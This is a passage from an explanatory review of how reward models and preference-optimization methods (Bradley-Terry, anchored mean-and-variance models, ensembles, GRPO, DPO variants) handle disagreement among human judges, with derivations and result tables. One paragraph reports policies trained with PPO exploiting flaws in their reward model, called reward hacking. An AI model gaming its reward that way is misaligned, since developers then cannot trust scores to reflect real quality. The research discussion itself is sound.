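2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives t₂ − t₁ = sd × (x₁ − x₂).
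3. So sd = (t₂ − t₁) / (x₁ − x₂), and mean = t₁ + sd × x₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people would place an answer above the low threshold and 16% above the high one, then x₁ is about 1 and x₂ about −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures for a second answer are 60% and 40%, its mean is also 0, but its standard deviation is about 4 because people disagree about it much more. Training adds the loss for the anchors, weighted by 0.1, to the loss for soft-label votes.

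The table shows results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on MultiPref. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Reward model | RewardBench: accuracy | RewardBench: Brier | PPE-P: accuracy | PPE-P: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 0.244 | 59.9% | 0.275 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 0.203 | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 0.178 | 60.9% | 0.233 |
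| Anchors from a Skywork reward model | 82.9% | 0.151 | 61.3% | 0.228 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 0.164 | 60.5% | 0.232 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 0.158 | 61.0% | 0.230 |

Anchors greatly improved scores on RewardBench but made little difference on human preferences (PPE-P). With 3 billion parameters, the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored 80.4% on RewardBench, against 71.7% for soft-label Bradley-Terry, and 58.2% on PPE-P, against 59.3%.

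Fang and colleagues conclude that the mean-and-variance model performs about as well as Bradley-Terry without anchors. This is fair for their smaller models, where each method did better on some datasets. At 8 billion parameters, however, the mean-and-variance model without anchors clearly beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, so a larger model may benefit from the extra flexibility even when the scale is arbitrary.

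The anchors come from other AI models, not from the people who disagreed. Either the Skywork model scores each answer or a DeepSeek model rates it on six qualities, and the thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The proof requires the anchors to reflect the same variation in human valuations that produced the votes, but a reward model gives an answer one fixed score, however much people disagree about it. If the new model predicted these labels perfectly, q₁ and q₂ would be 0 or 1 for every answer, which would imply no spread. The spread it learns from the anchors therefore reflects how hard the other model's scores are to predict, and only the votes contain information about human disagreement.

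Some of the improvement on RewardBench may also come from copying a better model, since the Skywork model that supplied anchors scores 93.1% there. Copying can't explain all of it, because the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored 83.1%, slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own 81.7%. But none of the baselines had the same extra labels. Training a Bradley-Terry model with them would show how much of the gain depends on learning a variance.

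The method works when its assumptions hold. The model recovered the known means and standard deviations in a simulation that drew the anchors from the same random values as the votes. It still outperformed the version without anchors even when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong. A developer could come closer to these conditions by asking several people whether each answer is good, normal or bad.

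### Ensembles that split like the voters

Most ensembles, or sets of reward models used together, are meant to measure model uncertainty. Lou and colleagues, for example, treated a large gap between the scores of three models as a sign that the models lacked relevant knowledge. With enough votes from human judges to train on, such models should agree.

Halpern and colleagues want the reward functions in an ensemble to keep disagreeing where people disagree, however many human votes they are trained on. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. Only the order of the scores matters, so each function's full weight counts towards the answer it scores higher, whatever the size of the gap.

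An ensemble can fit some voting patterns that a single score per answer cannot. Suppose that a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best single scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair, but three equally weighted reward functions match every vote exactly. An ensemble can also fit the earlier example in which 95% of judges prefer a corrected copy to the original, while a quite different answer beats both by 60 to 40.

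A small ensemble can come close for any population, as a simple sampling argument shows.

1. Represent each person by a reward function that ranks answers as they do. Together, these functions match every vote share exactly.
2. Draw k of them at random and give them equal weights. If the population's share on a pair is p, the share in the sample has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k).
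3. The average error over all pairs is therefore also at most 1/(4k) in expectation, so at least one set of k functions does this well.

Twenty-five functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points, regardless of the number of people or answers. Halpern and colleagues also prove that one can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population and lose little calibration. But they show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even with a single prompt and known vote shares.

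In practice, they build the ensemble one model at a time.

1. Train the first reward model to make σ(margin) match the vote shares, using squared error.
2. Convert it to yes-or-no votes and subtract these from the real vote shares. What remains is the residual.
3. Train another model to make σ(margin) match the residuals.
4. Add it to the ensemble, adjust all the weights to reduce the total error, and return to step 2.

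On the necklace pair, the first model votes for the long answer, which counts as 100%, so the residual is −40 percentage points. If the dataset lists pairs in random order, the squared errors balance so that the next model's effective target is 50% plus the residual, or 10%, and it learns to favour the short answer. On a unanimous pair that the first model gets right, the residual is zero and the target is 50%, so training doesn't push the next model toward either answer. Later models therefore concentrate on pairs where people disagree.

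Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models, each based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. They compared the ensembles' squared error on new prompts with the lowest error a single yes-or-no model could achieve, which comes from always picking the majority's choice. Ensembles of two to four models beat this baseline on every dataset, and improvements tapered off at around six models.

The baseline is weak, however. A yes-or-no model that correctly picks the majority's choice on a 60% pair has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. A soft-label Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% has no error. Even a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an error of only 0.1² = 0.01. In general, if the majority has a share of p, the yes-or-no error minus the error from predicting 50% is

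(1 − p)² − (p − 0.5)² = 0.75 − p.

So one can calculate how a constant prediction of 50% would compare with the baseline from the average majority share in each dataset.

| Dataset | Source of votes | Average majority share | Baseline's error minus the error from always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 people per pair | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 3.5 people per pair | 74% | 0.01 |
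| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | about 7.6 people per pair | 84% | −0.09 |

On MultiPref, two equally weighted reward functions that always contradict each other would easily beat the baseline, even though they contain no information about people's preferences. The result on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, is more impressive, because the ensemble must have learned something about those preferences to beat the baseline. The PersonalLLM result doesn't concern human disagreement, since all its votes come from reward models.

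A comparison with a soft-label Bradley-Terry model trained from the same Llama model would be more informative, because it would show whether vote patterns that no single score can fit are common enough to matter. Ensembles also have a use beyond prediction. A single model that correctly predicts that 60% of judges prefer the long necklace answer still ranks that answer first for everyone. Halpern and colleagues intend to train a separate policy on each reward function in the ensemble, so that a chatbot could offer several answers or let users choose between policies.

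The members of such an ensemble may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, and B is nobody's favourite. If people were instead spread equally over all six possible rankings, every pair would still split 50 to 50, but B would be the favourite of a third of them. An ensemble could match all the pairwise votes in the second population without any member ranking B first. As Halpern and colleagues point out, avoiding this requires a different kind of data, such as people's rankings of several answers or their choice of the best one.

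## Effects on the optimized policy: derivations and experiments

Users see only the policy's answers, so a reward model's prediction about a contested pair matters to them only through its effect on training. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026. The penalty's weight λ determines how far the policy should move for a given reward margin.

### From a small margin to a large change

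π(A) is the policy's probability of giving answer A, and ref(A) is the starting (reference) model's probability of giving it. The objective is the policy's average score minus λ times its average value of ln(π/ref). The best policy follows in four steps.

1. Move a tiny amount of probability ε from answer B to answer A. The average score rises by ε × m, where m is the margin.
2. The penalty rises by ε × λ × [ln(π(A)/ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/ref(B))].
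3. At the best policy, no such move helps, so the two changes are equal and m = λ × [ln(π(A)/π(B)) − ln(ref(A)/ref(B))].
4. Solving for the policy's odds gives π(A)/π(B) = ref(A)/ref(B) × e^(m/λ).

In the Bradley-Terry model, e^m equals p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a judge prefers A. So

policy odds = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ).

Gölz and colleagues prove that penalizing KL divergence is equivalent to capping it, so their results on how much value RLHF can lose apply here too. The table shows how often the best policy gives A rather than B when the reference model gives both equally often.

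| Reward model's probability for A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 79% | 79% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes the last two columns as raising population preferences to the 10th or 100th power.

The bottom row shows how overconfidence can skew the policy. When MultiPref annotators' preferences diverged, Zhang and colleagues' majority-trained reward model gave its favoured answer, on average, about an 80% chance of being preferred. If people split evenly on such a pair, the policy would learn to give one answer almost every time for no reason. A calibrated reward model would predict 50% and leave the reference odds unchanged. This is the right result for two synonyms, an example from *Diverse Preference Learning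 for Capabilities and Alignment*, because nobody minds which one the policy uses and the variation is worth keeping.

But calibration doesn't preserve diversity when one answer has a slight lead. At λ = 0.1, a reward model that correctly predicts a 60% preference for the long necklace answer still leads to a policy that gives that answer 98% of the time.

The formula also shows that a developer can correct uniform overconfidence by choosing a larger λ, because doubling every margin has the same effect as halving λ. This would cancel most of the overconfidence that majority voting adds. But no choice of λ can correct a reward model that is equally confident on contested and agreed pairs.

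These percentages describe the policy that training aims at. Developers usually stop before reaching it, so real policies should move less.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "preference collapse" to describe a policy that virtually ignores minority preferences. Without a penalty, collapse is unavoidable. If 51% of people prefer one answer and the reward model reflects this perfectly, always giving that answer produces the highest average score.

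Their main concern is the reference model, which can cause collapse even at λ = 1. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but the reference model gives A once for every 99 times it gives B. The policy's odds of giving A are then 1.5 to 99, or about 1.5% of the time, even if the reward model is accurate. Replacing KL divergence with related measures of distance doesn't remove the problem.

To see how common this is, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. They suspect the imbalance comes from the length of the answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words).

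This measure probably exaggerates the problem. If a model gave every word a probability of one half, a particular 53-word answer would be 2³⁰³ times as likely as a particular 356-word answer. But the model could still write long answers most of the time, because there are many more of them. Users wouldn't notice if the policy stopped producing one exact text unless it also stopped writing that kind of answer.

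The proposed remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. The policy maximizes the average of r − ln π, where r is the score. Let Z be the sum of e^r over all possible answers. Then

average of (r − ln π) = ln Z − KL divergence of π from e^r/Z.

The first term is fixed and the second is zero when π equals e^r/Z, so that policy is the best one. With two answers and a reward margin of 0.405, it gives the higher-reward answer 60% of the time and the other 40%.

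Matching produced gibberish when applied directly. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so nearly all possible texts are meaningless, and matching gives each of them some probability. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply matching only to answers to which the reference model assigns enough probability, and use the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

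With this change, the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But 1.57 is still a poor match. A policy would get the same figure if it always gave the answer that the reward model rated 21% likely to be preferred. Llama-2-7B's average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The divergence compares the policy only with the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy reflects people's votes better.

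Later work disagrees about whether the KL penalty protects diversity. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) says the penalty is commonly added to preserve diversity, but also cites a 2023 paper that blames it for the narrow range of political views that models express after RLHF. The formula for the policy's odds is consistent with both positions. A larger λ preserves more of the reference model's variety, but at λ = 0.1 the optimal policy still turns a 60% preference into 98%.

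A developer could separate the two effects, since the KL penalty has one part that rewards entropy and another that rewards text the reference model finds likely. If these parts have weights h and c, the best policy's odds are

(reference odds)^(c/h) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/h).

Setting h to 1 keeps a 60% preference at 60% when the reference odds are even, and c can then be adjusted to keep the text fluent.

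### When collapse matters

A policy that gives answers in proportion to the votes doesn't necessarily satisfy more people. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the policy can't tell which users prefer which. If it always gives A, 60% of users get the answer they prefer. If it gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, do. Variety is more useful when a user can see several answers or ask again, or when the conversation reveals what they want.

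The harm from collapse depends on how strongly people hold their preferences, which the vote split doesn't measure. The table shows the effect on two populations that both split 60 to 40 when the policy gives A 98% of the time instead of 60%.

| Population | Effect on the average person | Effect on the average supporter of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% gain 0.1 from A, 40% lose 0.1 | +0.008 | −0.04 |
| 60% gain 1 from A, 40% lose 4 | −0.38 | −1.52 |

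Collapse does the minority little harm in the first population and serious harm in the second. Matching the votes would also be a poor solution in the second, because everyone would get A 60% of the time when giving only B would be better on average. In cases like this one and the Pell Grant example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a developer needs to know how much people care or who is asking.

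Matching is also the wrong goal when judges split because some of them made a mistake. If 40% of judges chose B because they missed a false statement in it, a policy that matches their votes will repeat the falsehood 40% of the time, and collapse onto A would be better. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer.

### When training discards the size of the margin

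Even a perfectly calibrated margin can lose its meaning during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, generates several answers to each prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

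An alternative called RLOO subtracts the average of the other scores in the group from each score and doesn't divide the result. The table shows the advantages for three groups of four answers.

| Scores | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.013, 0.013, −0.013, −0.013 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.33, 1.33, −1.33, −1.33 |
| 0.02, 0, −2, −2 | 1.01, 0.99, −1, −1 | 1.35, 1.33, −1.34, −1.34 |

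A margin of 0.02 predicts that 50.5% of judges will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a margin of 2 predicts 88%, but GRPO treats the first two groups identically. In the third group, which also contains much worse answers, the small gap stays small. The distortion is therefore greatest when all the answers are about equally good, which is when a developer would want training to change the policy least.

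The KL penalty does little to limit the damage. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with a reward margin of 0.02, the reference policy gives them equal odds, and λ = 0.1. The optimal policy gives the higher-reward answer 55% of the time. With GRPO and groups of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 whenever the sampled answers differ, regardless of the margin. Ignoring details such as limits on update size, training therefore converges to the policy that would be optimal for a margin of 1, which favours the higher-reward answer by about 22,000 to 1.

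Dividing by the spread of scores across many prompts, rather than within each group, would keep small margins small relative to large ones. None of the policy experiments below isolates the effect of the division. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) names GRPO as an option but uses RLOO.

### Policies trained with the two-anchor model

Fang and colleagues tested whether their mean-and-variance reward model, which uses two quality thresholds as anchors, leads to better policies. They ran two tests using 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref. In the first, best-of-N selection, a small Llama model wrote several answers to each of 500 prompts and the reward model picked one. In the second, they trained the same Llama model on 20,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. A separate reward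 model, UltraRM-13b, scored the resulting answers as the gold standard.

The two-anchor models did best in best-of-N selection. Bradley-Terry with soft labels, Bradley-Terry with majority labels, and a mean-and-variance model without anchors performed similarly to one another. During PPO, training with the two-anchor models stayed stable, but gold scores soon fell for policies trained with the majority-label Bradley-Terry model or the model without anchors. Fang and colleagues attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model.

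The two tests plausibly differ because exaggerated margins can mislead PPO but not best-of-N selection. The experiment gives some support for soft labels as well as for anchors, since the paper doesn't report the same rapid decline for the soft-label model.

But UltraRM, the gold standard, gives each answer a single score, however much people disagree about it. A higher score therefore can't show whether the policy treats contested pairs better. The anchors also came from other AI models, so part of the advantage could reflect similar preferences among AI models.

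### Penalizing spread

A distributional reward model allows a developer to be cautious about answers that divide people. Instead of the mean, the policy can maximize a low quantile, which for a normal distribution is

mean + Φ⁻¹(q) × standard deviation,

where q is the chosen quantile and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a point on the normal curve. At q = 10%, that point is −1.28. Suppose one answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their scores are

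2 − 1.28 × 2 = −0.56 and 1.5 − 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.86.

The second answer wins despite its lower mean, because 90% of people value it at 0.86 or more. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same constant doesn't change the winner. Best-of-N selection can therefore use this rule even if the model's scale is arbitrary, but PPO uses the size of the lead, which depends on the scale.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested risk-averse scoring on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. The researchers counted how often each reward model trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness votes scored a jailbroken answer above a safe one. For risk-averse scoring, they used the 1% quantile.

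| Reward model | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models were worse than the ordinary one until Siththaranjan and colleagues added risk aversion. One would expect this improvement if helpful but harmful answers get wide distributions because some judges would reward them and others would reject them. However, the researchers only compared scores and didn't train a policy. A policy could learn to write harmful answers that get narrow distributions.

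Fang and colleagues likewise found that lower quantiles led to higher gold scores in best-of-N selection. They concluded that penalizing uncertainty makes selection more reliable. But their spread comes partly from the anchors, so this result may have little to do with human disagreement.

One objection to penalizing spread is that it favours bland answers. Suppose a funny poem has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and a dull one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At the 10% quantile, the funny poem scores 1.16 and the dull one 1.36, so the policy learns to write dull poems. Yet if people's valuations of the two poems are independent, 84% of people prefer the funny one.

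The rule can also hurt the minority it seems designed to protect. Suppose 20% of students value information about the Pell Grant at 10, the other 80% value it at −0.5, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Including it is worth 1.6 on average, but its 10% quantile is −0.5, so a risk-averse policy leaves it out. Optimizing a low quantile protects people from answers they would hate, but doesn't account for how much others would gain. This is reasonable when the bad outcome is a dangerous answer, but less so for poems or financial aid.

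### Asking a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also determine when to use a second model. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model that takes both answers to a prompt together and estimates the margin between them. It also outputs a separate uncertainty score, which rises as the pair becomes less like the training data. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more capable model, for judgment.

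This number is meant to measure model uncertainty, not disagreement among people. A close vote by itself doesn't trigger a referral, because Xu and colleagues expect a better judge to help little when the uncertainty is inherent in human preference.

On RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests reward models with subtle errors and misleading style, referring 44% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Referring the same number of pairs at random raised it to only 77.1%. The gains depended heavily on the subject.

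| Subject | Reward model alone | With 44% of pairs referred | DeepSeek-R1 on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.5% | 83.5% | 95.7% |
| Code | 54.2% | 78.3% | 87.8% |
| Chat | 67.1% | 73.2% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 91.2% | 92.7% | 92.0% |

Mathematics and code, which usually have right answers that a stronger model can find, each improved by 24 percentage points, while chat improved by 6.

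The effect on trained policies was much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, the starting model won 24.5% of comparisons. The trained policy won 28.1% without referrals, 28.5% with 17.5% of pairs referred at random, and 29.8% with the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs referred. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar benchmark, targeted referrals beat random ones by only half a percentage point.

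For contested pairs, referral could make the margin less accurate. If DeepSeek-R1 declares a tie, the system sets the margin to zero. If it names a winner, the system assigns that answer a probability close to 100%, and at 99% the margin would be 4.6. The AI judge in Zhang and colleagues' tests named a winner on about three quarters of diverging MultiPref pairs. If DeepSeek-R1 behaves similarly, an unfamiliar pair on which people split 60 to 40 will often get a margin more than ten times too large. Although a stronger judge can find an error that people overlooked, it cannot settle whether people should prefer long answers to short ones.

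### Training the policy directly on preferences

Many developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, relies on the third step of the derivation above, which expresses the margin in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Let Δ be the logarithm of the policy's odds between the two answers minus the logarithm of the reference odds. The implied margin is β × Δ, where DPO's coefficient β plays the role of λ. Training then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to this margin:

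−ln σ(β × Δ).

With hard labels, a larger Δ always reduces this loss, just as a larger margin does for a reward model. The simplest correction is to use soft labels, where p is the vote share:

−p ln σ(β × Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−β × Δ).

This version, known as conservative DPO, is minimized when σ(β × Δ) = p. The policy's odds are then the reference odds times (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), the same as in RLHF with a calibrated reward model.

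*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss,

−ln σ(β × (2p − 1) × Δ),

where p is the share for the more popular answer. The factor 2p − 1 is 0.9 for a 95% share, 0.2 for a 60% share and zero for an even split, so contested pairs have little influence on training. But for any share above 50%, a larger Δ still reduces the loss. The method slows the policy's movement towards the majority's choice without setting a point at which it should stop.

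The two losses also treat even splits differently. In conservative DPO, an even split pulls the policy back towards the reference odds. The paper describes such updates as unnecessary, and its own method ignores the pair. This discards useful information, because if judges split evenly between a long answer and a short one, the pair is evidence against a general preference for length that the policy may have picked up from other pairs.

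In experiments, ignoring close pairs worked better. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2-L to produce the soft labels and to judge the trained policies' answers against those of other models. The table shows how often the trained policies won.

| Training data and opponent | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue, against PaLM 2-L | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
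| Everyday plans, against PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, against GPT-4 | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Everyday plans without labels of 80% or more, against PaLM 2-L | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Models trained with conservative DPO predicted preferences best on average but wrote the worst answers. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* explains this with a simulation in which the training data had one peak among low-reward options and another among high-reward ones. Conservative DPO learned the preferences accurately, but the policy's most probable option remained at the low-reward peak. The language models in the experiments always picked the most probable next token, so a policy that still favoured a worse answer would give it every time.

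The evaluation is unsuited to judging how a policy handles disagreement. It tests one answer per prompt and counts wins, so a policy gains nothing from sometimes giving the less popular answer. The labels measure PaLM 2-L's uncertainty rather than human votes, and the same model judged the results. The experiment does show that fitting vote shares more accurately can produce worse answers if the policy stays too close to a poor starting point.

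### What DPO's coefficient controls

These methods are difficult to compare because β combines two quantities. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β equals λ, the strength of the KL penalty, divided by the scale of the noise in judges' votes. A β of 0.1 could mean λ = 0.1 with noise of 1, or λ = 0.5 with noise of 5, and preference data can't distinguish the two. A developer who keeps β fixed when moving to a dataset with noisier judges is therefore implicitly choosing a stronger KL penalty.

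The coefficient β also changes the speed of learning. When training starts, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −β/2, so a small β means small steps. In theory, a smaller β allows the policy to move further from the reference model. When Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent, the KL divergence per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, as the theory predicts. At β = 0.0005, however, the policy barely moved.

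The loss doesn't reveal such differences, because it depends only on the product of β and Δ. Two runs had almost identical validation losses, but one policy had moved about three times as far from the reference model, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov suggests dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the initial slope the same for every β.

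Geometric averaging multiplies β by 2p − 1, so it takes smaller steps on contested pairs. On the everyday plans, geometric averaging worked best at β = 0.3 and ordinary DPO at β = 0.1. Comparing the two at the same β would partly measure the difference in their learning speeds.

### A noise level for each prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise differ between prompts. In their model, the probability of a vote for the first answer is σ(gap/s), where s is the prompt's noise scale. A 60% vote then implies a gap of 0.405 if s is 1, and 0.81 if s is 2. Since votes reveal only the ratio, the researchers also use annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred the winner. The main version of their loss is

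−ln σ((β × Δ − target)/s),

where the target is larger for stronger preferences. A larger s leaves the target in place but makes the loss less sensitive to missing it.

Most prompts have only one comparison, which is too little to estimate s separately for each. The method therefore predicts it from the prompt.

1. Divide the prompts into five parts, and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the parts.
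2. Use each auxiliary policy to calculate β × Δ for the prompts it hasn't seen.
3. Train a small network to predict a value of s between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt, so that these results fit the loss as well as possible.
4. Fix the network and train the final policy.

Another version divides each answer's contribution to Δ by the answer's length. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat one trained with DPO, as scored by a Skywork reward model on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2.

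| | Same s for every prompt | Learned s |
|---|---|---|
| Without length correction | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| With length correction | 56.6% | 65.3% |

The learned scale helped this model much more when combined with the length correction. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it also helped without the correction, raising the win rate from 50.6% to 55.9%. The larger model also did best with a learned scale under a different judge, GPT-4.1. Against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, it won 21.6% of the time with a learned scale, 17.8% with a constant one and 16.4% with DPO. All these results come from one training run per method.

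It is unclear whether s measures disagreement. The network learns a larger s where the auxiliary policies fall short of the target, which could happen because annotators disagree, the task is hard, or the policies are poor at it. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the learned scale need not equal the noise in people's votes. They also prove that, without the length correction, two prompts can get different values of s just because the lengths of their answers vary by different amounts.
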